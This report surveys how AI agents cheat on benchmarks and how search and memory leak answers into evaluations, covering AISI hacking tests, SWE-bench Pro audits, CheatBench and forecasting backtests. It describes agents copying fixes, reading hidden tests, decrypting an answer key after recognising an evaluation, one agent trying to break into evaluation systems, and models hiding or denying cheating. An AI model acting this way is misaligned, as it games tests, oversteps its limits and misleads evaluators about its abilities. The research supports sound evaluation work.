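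Other experiments also found that instructions can reduce cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues cite work by Zhong and colleagues on ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. Stricter instructions reduced cheating on these tasks from over 85% to as little as 1%. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a single line, either "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work. This often reduced cheating a lot, but not reliably, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work.

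An evaluator should therefore include such an instruction, but can't assume it has worked. The instruction also changes what the test measures, because a model that behaves well when warned may not do so in ordinary use, where people rarely spell out every way of cheating.

### The UK institute's tests

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed. It covers hacking tasks in which the agent must find a hidden string and stay within set limits. An agent cheats if it goes outside those limits or breaks an explicit rule.

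All five models that AISI tested cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from the institute's chart, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. The rates didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

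These attempts may not have raised any published score. AISI reads the transcripts by hand before it reports a capability result, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results. This extra work slows down every evaluation.

When asked, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning wasn't much more helpful for detecting cheating. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

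The attempts can also do harm beyond a wrong score. AISI had mistakenly made one task impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. In August AISI reported a separate incident, in which agents acted against real people during a test, and it paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since restricted internet access and begun monitoring runs live.

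### Agents that arrive with the answers

Sometimes an agent's scaffold supplies the answers. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on command-line tasks, and companies submit results for their own agents to its public leaderboard. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes three such entries. One, QuantFlow's Pilot, uploaded each task's test folder during agent setup, which QuantFlow called an accident left over from its internal testing code. Another, OpenBlock's OB-1, contained encrypted solutions inside the agent program, and the company later apologised. The benchmark's team removed both Pilot and OB-1.

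The third agent, ForgeCode, begins each task by writing itself a file of instructions. In several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The team changed the scores for those runs to zero but left the entry up, because an agent that exploits a loophole loses only the points for that run. The team removes the whole submission if the developer changes the benchmark or gives the agent information about specific tasks.

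A well-isolated container would have stopped ForgeCode's downloads, but it would not have stopped OB-1, which already contained the solutions. Catching that requires inspecting the agent or its traces. Terminal-Bench now requires a trace for every passing run and has a model check them all.

### What happened with newer models

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, reviewed 3,810 passing runs for Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks. They called a run a violation only if its record showed a specific shortcut, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and a link to the grade. They compared models on tasks that all the models had passed, and counted a task if any passing attempt at it was a violation.

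On SWE-bench Pro, the violation rate for Anthropic's models rose from 24% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% with Fable 5, then fell to 11% with Fable 5.1. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 2% with GPT-5.1 to 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero with GPT-6 Astra. The most common violation was taking the fix from the project's Git history.

The models didn't all have the same access to the network or to that history, so a change in the setup could explain part of the fall. Phan and colleagues provide some evidence that the models changed too. The fix is always in the Git history in their software tasks. GPT-6 Astra never looked for it, while Fable 5.1 did on 10% of tasks. Both figures are close to those of Luo and colleagues.

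This restraint doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, includes opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task. In one, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, but a file elsewhere on the machine contains the coordinates. GPT-6 Astra cheated in 90% of the mathematical research tasks and all of the routine calculation tasks. Average rates across the ten kinds ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. The scaffold can matter as much as the model. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 42% of the time in its provider's scaffold and 97% in a general-purpose one. Phan and colleagues designed CheatBench to tempt agents, so these rates don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary benchmarks.

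The comparison by Luo and colleagues also suggests that copying had raised scores by less than the number of tasks the models cheated on. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer SWE-bench Pro tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. But Fable 5.1 still passed the other 24 tasks that Fable 5 had cheated on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on 71 tasks, yet GPT-6 Astra passed only 8 fewer in total without cheating on any. The newer models may simply be better, so this doesn't prove that the older ones could have solved the tasks without cheating. It is consistent, though, with the result for Opus 4.8, which could solve most of the hacking puzzles whose answers it had copied.

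On some tasks, the shortcut accounts for almost the whole score. One task in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam requires the agent to reconstruct a technical description of an industrial robot from its parts. Three models passed by downloading an existing description. When Luo and colleagues cut off the network and gave each model three new attempts, only one of the nine attempts passed.

They also found that a repair can look complete when it isn't. On one SWE-bench Pro task, they closed the route an agent had used to reach a hidden test, and repeating that agent's steps no longer worked. But a readable copy of the test was still elsewhere in the container, and one of seven new attempts read it. Repeating the old steps couldn't reveal this because it tested only the old route.

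### Why the reported rates differ so much

The audits count different things, and divide by different totals:

| Audit | What counts | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | Solved with an answer found online | All runs | 0.3% |
| AISI, hacking tasks | Any attempt to cheat | All runs | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no instruction | Passes that involved cheating | Passes | 37.1% |
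| The same passes | Passes that involved cheating | All runs | 15.4% |
| Shao and colleagues, Frontier Science | Misleading credit | Passes | 67.0% |
| The same passes | Misleading credit | All runs | 34.5% |
| Luo and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | At least one knowing violation | Tasks passed | 0% to 73% |

Dividing by passing runs instead of all runs roughly doubles the rate in two of these audits. That choice doesn't explain the biggest disagreement, which is about Cybench, because Kouremetis and colleagues' figure is about 50 times CAISI's even as a share of all runs.

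Part of that comes from the detection method. CAISI counted a run only if the answer the agent found had led to the solution. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted a pass if the agent had searched for the puzzle or its competition by name, even if the results didn't help. Auditors have no agreed rule for what to count. *BenchShield* (2026) notes that benchmarks differ on whether to count a failed attempt, or an honest solution that follows an abandoned attempt.

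The two studies also used different models and tools. In CAISI's logs, only o3 and GPT-5 had found answers online, and they were among the newest models CAISI examined. Most of the models in *Every Model Cheats* are newer still. The agents in that paper also had a search tool, while CAISI's had to reach the web through the command line or their own code.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' prompts may already have discouraged cheating. This can't explain CAISI's low figure, because CAISI's Cybench prompt had no rule against looking up answers. CAISI noted this when it added such a rule.

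A single model's cheating rate can vary with the choice of tasks. Luo and colleagues cite an audit by the evaluation group METR, in which o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on one set of research tasks and 0.7% on a more general set. One possible reason is that o3 could see how scores were calculated on the first set.

Cases of agents reaching the answers can be very rare when isolation is in place. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, describes an audit of 4,352 runs with isolated workspaces and restricted tools. The grading files were added only after the agent had stopped. The audit confirmed four cases, all on the same task. These runs were for training a model, not for a benchmark, so they are only loosely comparable.

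### Is it cheating or competence?

Many of these agents arguably did nothing wrong. In the first condition of *Every Model Cheats*, they had a search tool and no rule against using it to find solutions. A programmer who finds that someone has already fixed a bug should use the fix, and a security tester who finds a password in an unprotected file has found a real weakness. Phan and colleagues partly agree. They think an agent that looks up an existing proof may be doing exactly what an ordinary user wants, but is cheating if the user has set the problem as an interview test.

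The objection is a good reason not to blame the agent, but it doesn't make the score valid. A company that wants an agent to repair its software has bugs that nobody has fixed yet, so the ability to find published fixes won't help. As CAISI's *Background* points out, counting passes that rely on those fixes also disadvantages models that keep to the spirit of the task.

The objection is stronger when the real job includes using the resource. Agents in CAISI's cybersecurity tests used the internet to read documentation, install software and look up the factors of large numbers, as human testers do. Blocking internet access entirely would have made the agents look less capable than they are, so CAISI kept a list of approved sites.

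Almost every bug in today's repair benchmarks has a published fix, because the tasks are built from those fixes, but most new bugs don't have one. A benchmark that counted any fix as a success, including a copied one, would therefore need about the same share of unsolved bugs as an agent would meet at work to predict how well it would do there.

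## How can an agent search for information without finding the answer or reading the future?

A software-repair benchmark still tests repair skill when the network is off, but a research or forecasting benchmark has to let the agent search, because looking things up is part of the skill being tested. The harness must therefore withhold certain pages, including copies of the benchmark's answers and, if the agent is supposed to act at a past date, anything published since then, even though nobody has a complete list of either.

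### Benchmark answers on the open web

Researchers usually publish their benchmarks for others to use, so an agent with a search tool may find the questions and answers online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, call this form of solution contamination "search-time contamination".

The Scale AI team tested three Perplexity search agents on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions written by experts), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Users had uploaded copies of these benchmarks to Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The team logged the web addresses each agent retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if an address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

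About 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam were contaminated, as were about 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of the exam, and gave the copy's answer instead.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents did much better on the contaminated questions than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were contaminated, the drop changes the score on the whole exam by about half a point at most, which matters only when models' scores are very close.

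Blocking Hugging Face still leaves copies and sample questions in papers, blogs and other datasets. Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, so newer pages had raised them. Some of that gain may have been legitimate, and Perplexity's date filter can miss pages that lack a recorded date.

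In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the text of the pages as well as their addresses. They ran the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks. A program searched each page for the question's wording, and a language model judged whether the page also gave the answer. The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions on MedMCQA, which uses Indian medical entrance exams.

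Suspicious web addresses did not reliably predict inflated scores. When one appeared in the search results, the agent did better than on other questions in four of the benchmarks and worse in two. The inflation depended on whether the agent read a page containing the answer. On MedMCQA, its provisional answers were right 19% of the time before it read such a page and 79% afterwards. The 19% figure is somewhat too low because the researchers counted missing provisional answers as wrong.

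An agent can also find many answers without scoring much higher. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. Its score rose only from 97% without search to 99% with it, because it had little room to improve.

Limiting an agent to reputable sources doesn't always keep it from finding the answers. Valyu, an agent that appears to search mostly curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the MedQA answers. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, its leakage rate was 78%.

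### Blocklists, canary strings and encryption

A blocklist is a list of sites or pages that the harness removes from search results. It works for known copies of a benchmark, but someone can upload a new copy at any time. Restricting access to the original has the same weakness. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA both require users to request access on Hugging Face, but anyone with access can upload a public copy, and the agents in Scale AI's study found such copies.

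A canary string is a unique, meaningless sequence of characters that a benchmark's builders put in its files. AI developers can search their training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. Evaluators can search for it to find copies online, or have the harness drop pages that contain it. This only works if people who copy the benchmark leave the string in. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA with the string removed.

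Searching the retrieved pages for the question's text doesn't require help from whoever copied the question, but it can miss paraphrases. Han and colleagues recommend using several filters together, then having people or models review the agents' logs.

Builders can also encrypt the answers so that they don't show up in an ordinary search. BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, has an encrypted answer key. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes a case that came to light in March 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and decrypted the key. Encryption keeps an agent from finding the answers by accident, but it may not stop a capable agent that looks for them. Outsiders who grade their own runs need a way to read the answers, and an agent may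 be able to use it too.

Unintended solutions had little effect on the overall score. In a correction to its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said an improved check had flagged 11 of them in a test where several copies of the model worked together. Anthropic extended the blocklist and reran those 11 problems. The model still solved 8, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only 5 of its 11 flagged problems on the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

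For tests with a single copy of each model, Anthropic marked the newly flagged solutions wrong without rerunning them, which was probably too harsh.

### Why a date filter lets the future in

Researchers often test forecasting agents on events that have already happened, because waiting for new ones can take months. This creates a risk of lookahead, since any later news report could reveal the outcome, even if its writer had never heard of the benchmark.

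An obvious safeguard is a search engine's date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this filter on 393 questions from Metaculus, a site where people forecast public events. A language model wrote 10 to 20 searches for each question. The researchers collected about 100 pages per question through Google, with the filter set to the day the question opened, and did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A model rated each page from 0 (no later information, or none that mattered) to 4 (reveals the answer).

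| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page of major leakage (rated 3 or 4) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The ratings are imperfect. They exactly matched human labels for 76% of 134 pages, though most disagreements were by a single step.

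Pages first published before the cutoff can contain later information because people update them. One question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017, but its owners had added launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

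Checking a page's date doesn't reliably keep out later information, because the date can be wrong. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Sometimes a page leaks the answer by leaving something out. For example, a timeline of US-Iran relations that runs to 2025 and mentions no war answers the question of whether war would break out by 2024.

The order of search results can also leak information, even if every page really dates from before the cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The city's Institute of Virology appeared prominently, though it became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned a page about how the US Electoral College works. The engine was ranking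 old pages using later information about which topics became important.

A filter that checks page contents can't correct a bad ranking. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word matching or with an embedding model trained before the events. An embedding model turns text into numbers so that a computer can find passages with similar meanings. Either ranking method may give worse search results.

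### How much a leak improves a forecast

Forecasting benchmarks usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. One who always says 50% scores 0.25.

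Under this formula, forecasters get the best expected score by giving honest probabilities. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A forecast of 100% has a worse expected score of 0.20, because it gets a full-point penalty the one time in five that the event doesn't happen.

El Lahib and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on 93 yes-or-no questions from after its knowledge cutoff, giving it different sets of the Google pages retrieved for them. With only leak-free pages, its Brier score was 0.242, almost the same as with no pages (0.244). With only the pages rated 3 or 4, its score improved to 0.108. A researcher who trusted the date filter could have mistaken this improvement for research skill.

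The experiment used only questions for which at least one page gave away the answer, and in the leaky condition the model received about five leaky pages per question and no clean ones. An ordinary test would therefore show a different amount of inflation.

### Checking live pages one by one

Another approach is to search the live web and check each page before the agent sees it. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a language model the question, the cutoff date and the true answer, and it removes anything that is from after the cutoff or reveals the answer. They chose this over filtering pages by date because some pages gain new content after their listed date. For example, a Yahoo Finance page of past share prices can have an old date in the search index while its table runs to the present.

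On 61 past questions, this filter lowered the scores of agents running on five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100. Leaks probably explain much of the drop, but the filter can also remove legitimate evidence. In one case, it withheld a forecast of award nominations because the forecast matched the outcome, even though it was published two days before the announcement and an agent working on that date could have read it.

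*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) presents FABench, a benchmark in which a model reviews pages without being told the question or the answer. The model judges only whether a page's text could have been public before the cutoff. If that remains unclear, the harness withholds the whole page. The reviewer held back 16% of about 300,000 pages. In a sample of 3,087, it let through 14 that a more careful review by the same model judged to be leaks.

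The two reviews could have missed the same leaks, so a better check is to compare the agents' scores with the scores they get when searching an archive saved before the cutoff. All eight models scored slightly higher with screened web search than with the archive, but never by more than 1.5 points on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. This suggests that any remaining leaks weren't helping much.

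Paleka and colleagues point out that filtering can also hide misleading evidence that a forecaster would have faced at the time. For example, an old article may have pointed to the wrong outcome until its publisher added the real one. The filter removes the updated article, so the agent never sees the original version.

### FutureSim's dated news archive

A frozen corpus is a fixed, time-stamped collection of documents that the agent searches instead of the live web. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources. The articles are copies that Common Crawl saved at the time, so later edits don't affect them.

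The test replays about three months of news:

1. The simulation opens on 24 December 2025 with 330 questions, such as who will become Nepal's next prime minister. The agent can read the 7.12 million articles published by then.
2. The agent searches the archive with a tool that returns five short passages at a time and never goes past the simulated date. It has no web access, and later articles are not in its container.
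3. For each question, it can submit up to five possible answers with probabilities, and revise them later.
4. When the agent ends the day, the harness adds the next day's articles. It also gives the agent the outcomes of any questions that have been settled, along with its scores.
5. The simulation ends after the last question is settled, on 28 March 2026.

Goel and colleagues first tried live search with a date filter. But on a simulated day in January, the search engine Brave returned a page dated 9 January that named the medallists in an Olympic ski race held in February.

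They also limited leaks through ranking by using an embedding model that finished training in mid-2025, before any of the events. But even an archive with correct dates can contain the answer if the question is dated too late. One question asked which country a health agency would review alongside the United States at a meeting in April 2026, but news reports had made it clear by November 2025 that it would be Mexico. The researchers therefore moved each question's date back to the first day the answer was certain, and discarded questions settled before January.

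FutureSim's main measure is a "Brier skill score". A forecast scores 1 if it puts all the probability on the correct answer and −1 if it puts all of it on wrong answers. Making no forecast scores 0.

The frozen corpus still tests how well an agent searches. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.5 answered each question the day before it was settled. It got 31.2% right when it could search the archive freely, about twice its score when it was given only the results of one search for the question's title. In the full simulation, its accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.9% when no new articles arrived.

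### Hindcast's replay of prediction markets

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with human forecasters from the same date. It uses Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 60 cents can be read as a forecast of about a 60% chance.

For each settled market, the harness picks a past date as the cutoff and lets the agent search an archive of about 221,000 Reddit posts and 18 million comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Each search covers only the months up to the cutoff, and the database then checks the exact time of every post. The same check applies when the agent opens a thread, so it sees only replies written by the cutoff.

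After a few rounds of searching, the agent gives a probability, and the harness compares it with both the outcome and the market price at the cutoff. Suppose the price was 60 cents, the agent said 75%, and the event happened. The agent's Brier score is 0.0625, which is better than the market's 0.16. Comparing with the market is useful because whether a Brier score is good depends on how hard the questions are.

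Ye and colleagues tested nine models on 216 markets, and access to the archive improved the Brier score of eight. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, from 0.234 to 0.179. Searching helped most on sports and awards, but it often worsened forecasts about entertainment, where most questions asked whether a song would top the US charts. Few songs do, so models without search usually predicted no and were right. With search, they found fans' excitement and treated it as evidence that the song would succeed.

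The agent can't read future posts, but Ye and colleagues used the outcomes to choose the markets, so these results don't show how useful search is for forecasting in general. They kept only markets for which a model that knew which side had won found strong Reddit evidence from before the market closed. Wang, Wang and Deng point out that this favours questions the archive can already answer.

### What a frozen corpus leaves out

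An agent on the live web can follow an unexpected idea to a company's website or a government filing. In a frozen corpus, it can do this only if someone saved the page. FutureSearch tries to anticipate which pages agents will need. According to its *Backtesting with LLMs*, the company sends out research agents before an event and saves 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each question. This gives much better coverage than a news archive, but the company has to start collecting before it knows the outcomes. Its newest benchmark has 1,907 questions, according to Epoch AI's *BTF-3*.

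FABench found that adding screened web search to a news archive improved scores in technology, health and culture. The archive alone raised scores by about 1.7 to 3.5 points over no search, depending on the field, while the two together raised them by 4.0 to 6.3. Questions in these fields often ask whether a product launch or a drug approval will happen on time, and the best evidence may be on a company's or regulator's website. Adding the web made little difference in finance and economics, where the news covers scheduled announcements closely.

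A missing source can also make an agent look slow. In FutureSim, GPT-5.5's forecasts for Nepal's prime minister moved in the same direction as Polymarket's prices but lagged slightly. Goel and colleagues attribute the lag to the archive's lack of social media posts.

Searching a frozen corpus is also different from searching the web. A tool that returns five passages from a news archive doesn't test whether an agent can deal with broken pages, advertising and unreliable sites. An earlier FutureSearch benchmark was more realistic because it used Google's live rankings and then dropped any page that wasn't in its archive. However, El Lahib and colleagues note that live rankings can let later events influence the order of the results.

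A frozen corpus also doesn't prevent a model from recalling what it learned in training. FABench and FutureSim therefore use events from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and their builders have to replace the questions as models with later cutoffs come out.

Some models may still benefit from knowing about events just after the cutoff. On FutureSearch's leaderboard, the models' training data ends between June 2025 and May 2026, while the saved pages date from late April to May 2026. The company found no sign that any model knew the outcomes, but warns that more recent knowledge of the world may be an advantage.

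## Can a model be told to ignore what it already knows?

A dated archive doesn't stop a model from recalling outcomes it learned in training. Evaluators still often test forecasting and trading agents on past events, because they can grade each forecast immediately and draw on decades of elections and share prices.

A model can't recall events from after its training cutoff, but few such events are available for testing. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs, which leaves the fewest later events to test them on. A fair comparison of several models requires events later than all of their cutoffs. Many researchers therefore use older events and tell the model to pretend it doesn't know the outcomes, for example by using only what people knew before 1 January 2023.

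### How exact is a knowledge cutoff?

A model doesn't know everything before its stated cutoff equally well. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly US economic figures. For most of the data series, its errors roughly doubled in the quarters leading up to its stated cutoff of April 2024. One likely reason is that news reports cover a new figure at once, while books and academic papers about the period take months or years to appear. A model can also know things from after its cutoff, because newer text can get into the training data by mistake and people who help train the model later may pass on what they know.

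In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured where a model's knowledge ends by asking it multiple-choice questions about dated US financial facts. They put the boundary at the last quarter in which the model's accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. The boundary for GPT-5 was the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B's boundary was mid-2021, earlier than the December 2023 cutoff that Meta states.

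An evaluator who trusted Meta's date would have been too cautious, which is the safer mistake. But a boundary measured on share prices and inflation figures may not hold for other subjects, since a model that can't recall monthly inflation may well recall who won an election. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in the Bank of Russia working paper *Fake Date Tests*, avoid the word "cutoff" as too vague and treat only the period after a model's release as safe.

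### Real and instructed ignorance

Li and colleagues tested whether models can ignore what they learned in training when told to. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments, of which 201 were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 after the latest. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. They therefore had to ignore what they had learned about the earlier questions' outcomes, whereas the later outcomes weren't in their training data. If the instruction worked, the forecasts should have been about equally accurate on both sets.

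The forecasts were clearly better on the earlier set. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two sets, leaving 52%. For example, a model might score 0.14 on the earlier questions without the instruction and 0.24 on the later ones, where lower is better. If the instruction raised the earlier score to 0.188, the gap would shrink from 0.10 to 0.052, or 52% of its original size. The 52% is the share of the advantage that remained, not the share of forecasts that were contaminated.

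The instruction's effect varied widely by subject, closing 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

They also asked the models to reason step by step. Without the date instruction, this made forecasts worse on the earlier questions and better on the later ones, so the gap narrowed. With the instruction, step-by-step reasoning changed the gap little, from 0.064 to 0.067 for six ordinary models and from 0.086 to 0.097 for three models trained specifically to reason.

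Reading the reasoning traces wouldn't have exposed the problem, because about 98% of them contained no reference to anything after the permitted date. Some violations were obvious. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the parliaments that had ratified Finland's entry and gave a probability of 100%. Other cases are impossible to judge. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a lasting ceasefire by 2024, a Gemini model reasoned that such ceasefires are rare, suggested a rough starting estimate of 10% to 20%, and then forecast 4%. It may have remembered that there was no ceasefire, or it may just have lowered a sensible estimate.

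Li and colleagues think that training models to reason teaches them to justify remembered answers without mentioning the memory. Their results don't establish this, because the three reasoning models may simply remember more.

### Were the later questions harder?

The gap would mean little if the later questions were harder for everyone. To check, Li and colleagues looked at what human forecasters on Metaculus predicted in the first two weeks of each question. They scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. The 0.011 difference is only about 11% to 17% of the gaps that remained under the instruction.

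However, the human comparison doesn't account for how far ahead the model would have to predict. The forecasters knew the current news, but a model that fully obeyed the instruction would use only what was known by January 2023. It would have to predict less than a year and a half ahead for the earlier questions and at least two years ahead for the later ones. Longer forecasts are usually harder, so some gap could remain even without a leak.

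Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could know. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' knowledge cutoffs, which they give as around the turn of the year for DeepSeek-V3.2 and September 2024 for GPT-5.1. Each model's scores also got sharply worse at its own cutoff.

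This is the best evidence that memory explains most of the gap, but it depends on the cutoffs being correct. Qian and colleagues found no published cutoff for DeepSeek-V3.2. Its knowledge cutoff for financial facts was the third quarter of 2024, the same as GPT-5's, but the cutoff may be some months later for major news events. Li and colleagues acknowledge they can't completely rule out a difference in difficulty.

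### What a declared date changes

Many backtests tell the model to treat a past date as today, without forbidding it to use later knowledge. Qian and colleagues tested this with 2,226 facts from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic figures, share prices and Federal Reserve rate decisions. For US inflation in June 2023, for example, the model had to choose between 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. Each value appeared twice, once as an outcome the model already knew and once as a prediction, so each choice gave both an answer and the model's claim about where it came from.

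The researchers then asked again, but told the model to assume that today was 31 May 2023 and to answer as of that date. They did the same for every fact, using a date just before the month in question.

| Model | Claims to know, without and with a date | Correct answers, without and with a date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
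| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |

GPT-5 almost stopped claiming to know the outcomes but still got nearly as many right. DeepSeek claimed to know them more often, and its accuracy also barely changed. The accuracy figures exclude numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating last month's value. Random guessing would score about 27%.

To see how much of GPT-5's accuracy came from memory, Qian and colleagues split the facts at the point where its knowledge ends. Inside that window, it labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. After the window, only 39% of its answers were correct. A backtest on the earlier period would count the 82% as forecasting skill, though 39% is much closer to what the model can do when it doesn't know the outcome. (It can still beat chance by extending a trend.)

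Harder questions are unlikely to explain this, because the options for each series are always about one typical monthly change apart, and the true value is equally likely to be the lowest, the highest or one in between.

An evaluator might ask the model which facts it knows and drop those from the test. For GPT-5, the test would keep 46% of the facts inside its window, and the model would still answer 75% of those correctly. For example, without a declared date, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then picked the correct $55.51. It could have guessed one such answer by luck, but luck can't explain 75% accuracy.

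### Why instructions work on some tasks

Telling the model to ignore what it knew closed about half the gap in Li and colleagues' study but barely changed accuracy in Qian and colleagues' study. Only Li's prompt explicitly ruled out later knowledge. The tasks also differed. A model that forecasts a probability can move its answer towards 50%, while a model answering a multiple-choice question sees the true value among the options.

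Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *ExAnte* that the effect of telling a model not to use later information depends heavily on the task. When GPT-4o had to predict share prices a year ahead, the instruction cut its leakage rate from 87% to 7%. A prediction counted as a leak if it came within 3% of the real price and the model could recall that price when asked directly. When the task was to list notable research papers published before a given date, a similar instruction did not reduce the leakage rate, which went from 82% to 86%.

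The instruction stopped GPT-4o from giving the share prices it remembered, but didn't make it forecast as it would have if it had never seen them. The average difference between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from $72 without the instruction to $491 with it, which is more than most of these shares cost at the time.

Instructions to ignore later information also work less well for events soon after the declared date. Despite such an instruction, GPT-4o gave an event's exact date 38% of the time when the event was a week after the declared date, and 3.5% of the time when it was a year after. This is a problem for trading backtests, which often ask about the next day or week.

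### Testing whether forecasts draw on memory

High accuracy alone doesn't prove that a model remembered the outcome. Crane and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to forecast as if today were a past date, and it was about as accurate as professional forecasters, and often slightly better. They didn't take this as proof of lookahead, because a language model might be a good forecaster.

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) instead checked whether a model forecasts better in the cases it remembers. They used Llama-3.3-70B and 91,357 news headlines about US companies from 2012 to 2023. The model rated each headline as good (coded as 1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price.

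A separate prompt contained only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the next trading day. The model had to answer whether the price had gone "up" or "down", or say "unknown". The recall score is the probability the model gives to "up" plus the probability it gives to "down". In July 2020, for example, Kodak's shares rose as much as 318% the day after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only the name, ticker symbol and date, the model gave "up" a probability of 99.99%.

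Gao and colleagues then fit this equation, along with terms for each company and date:

next-day return = b₁ × rating + b₂ × recall + b₃ × (rating × recall) + error

In the test, b₃ was positive, which means that the ratings predicted returns better when the model recalled the day. Each step up in the rating went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when the recall score was 0, and 0.30 points higher when it was 1.

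A positive result suggests that memory is helping the forecasts, but doesn't measure by how much. This interpretation also assumes that the recall score is unrelated to how strongly prices react to news. That is doubtful, because the average score peaked in 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely. The model may recall dramatic days better, and headlines may also move prices more on those days, which could make b₃ positive without any leak.

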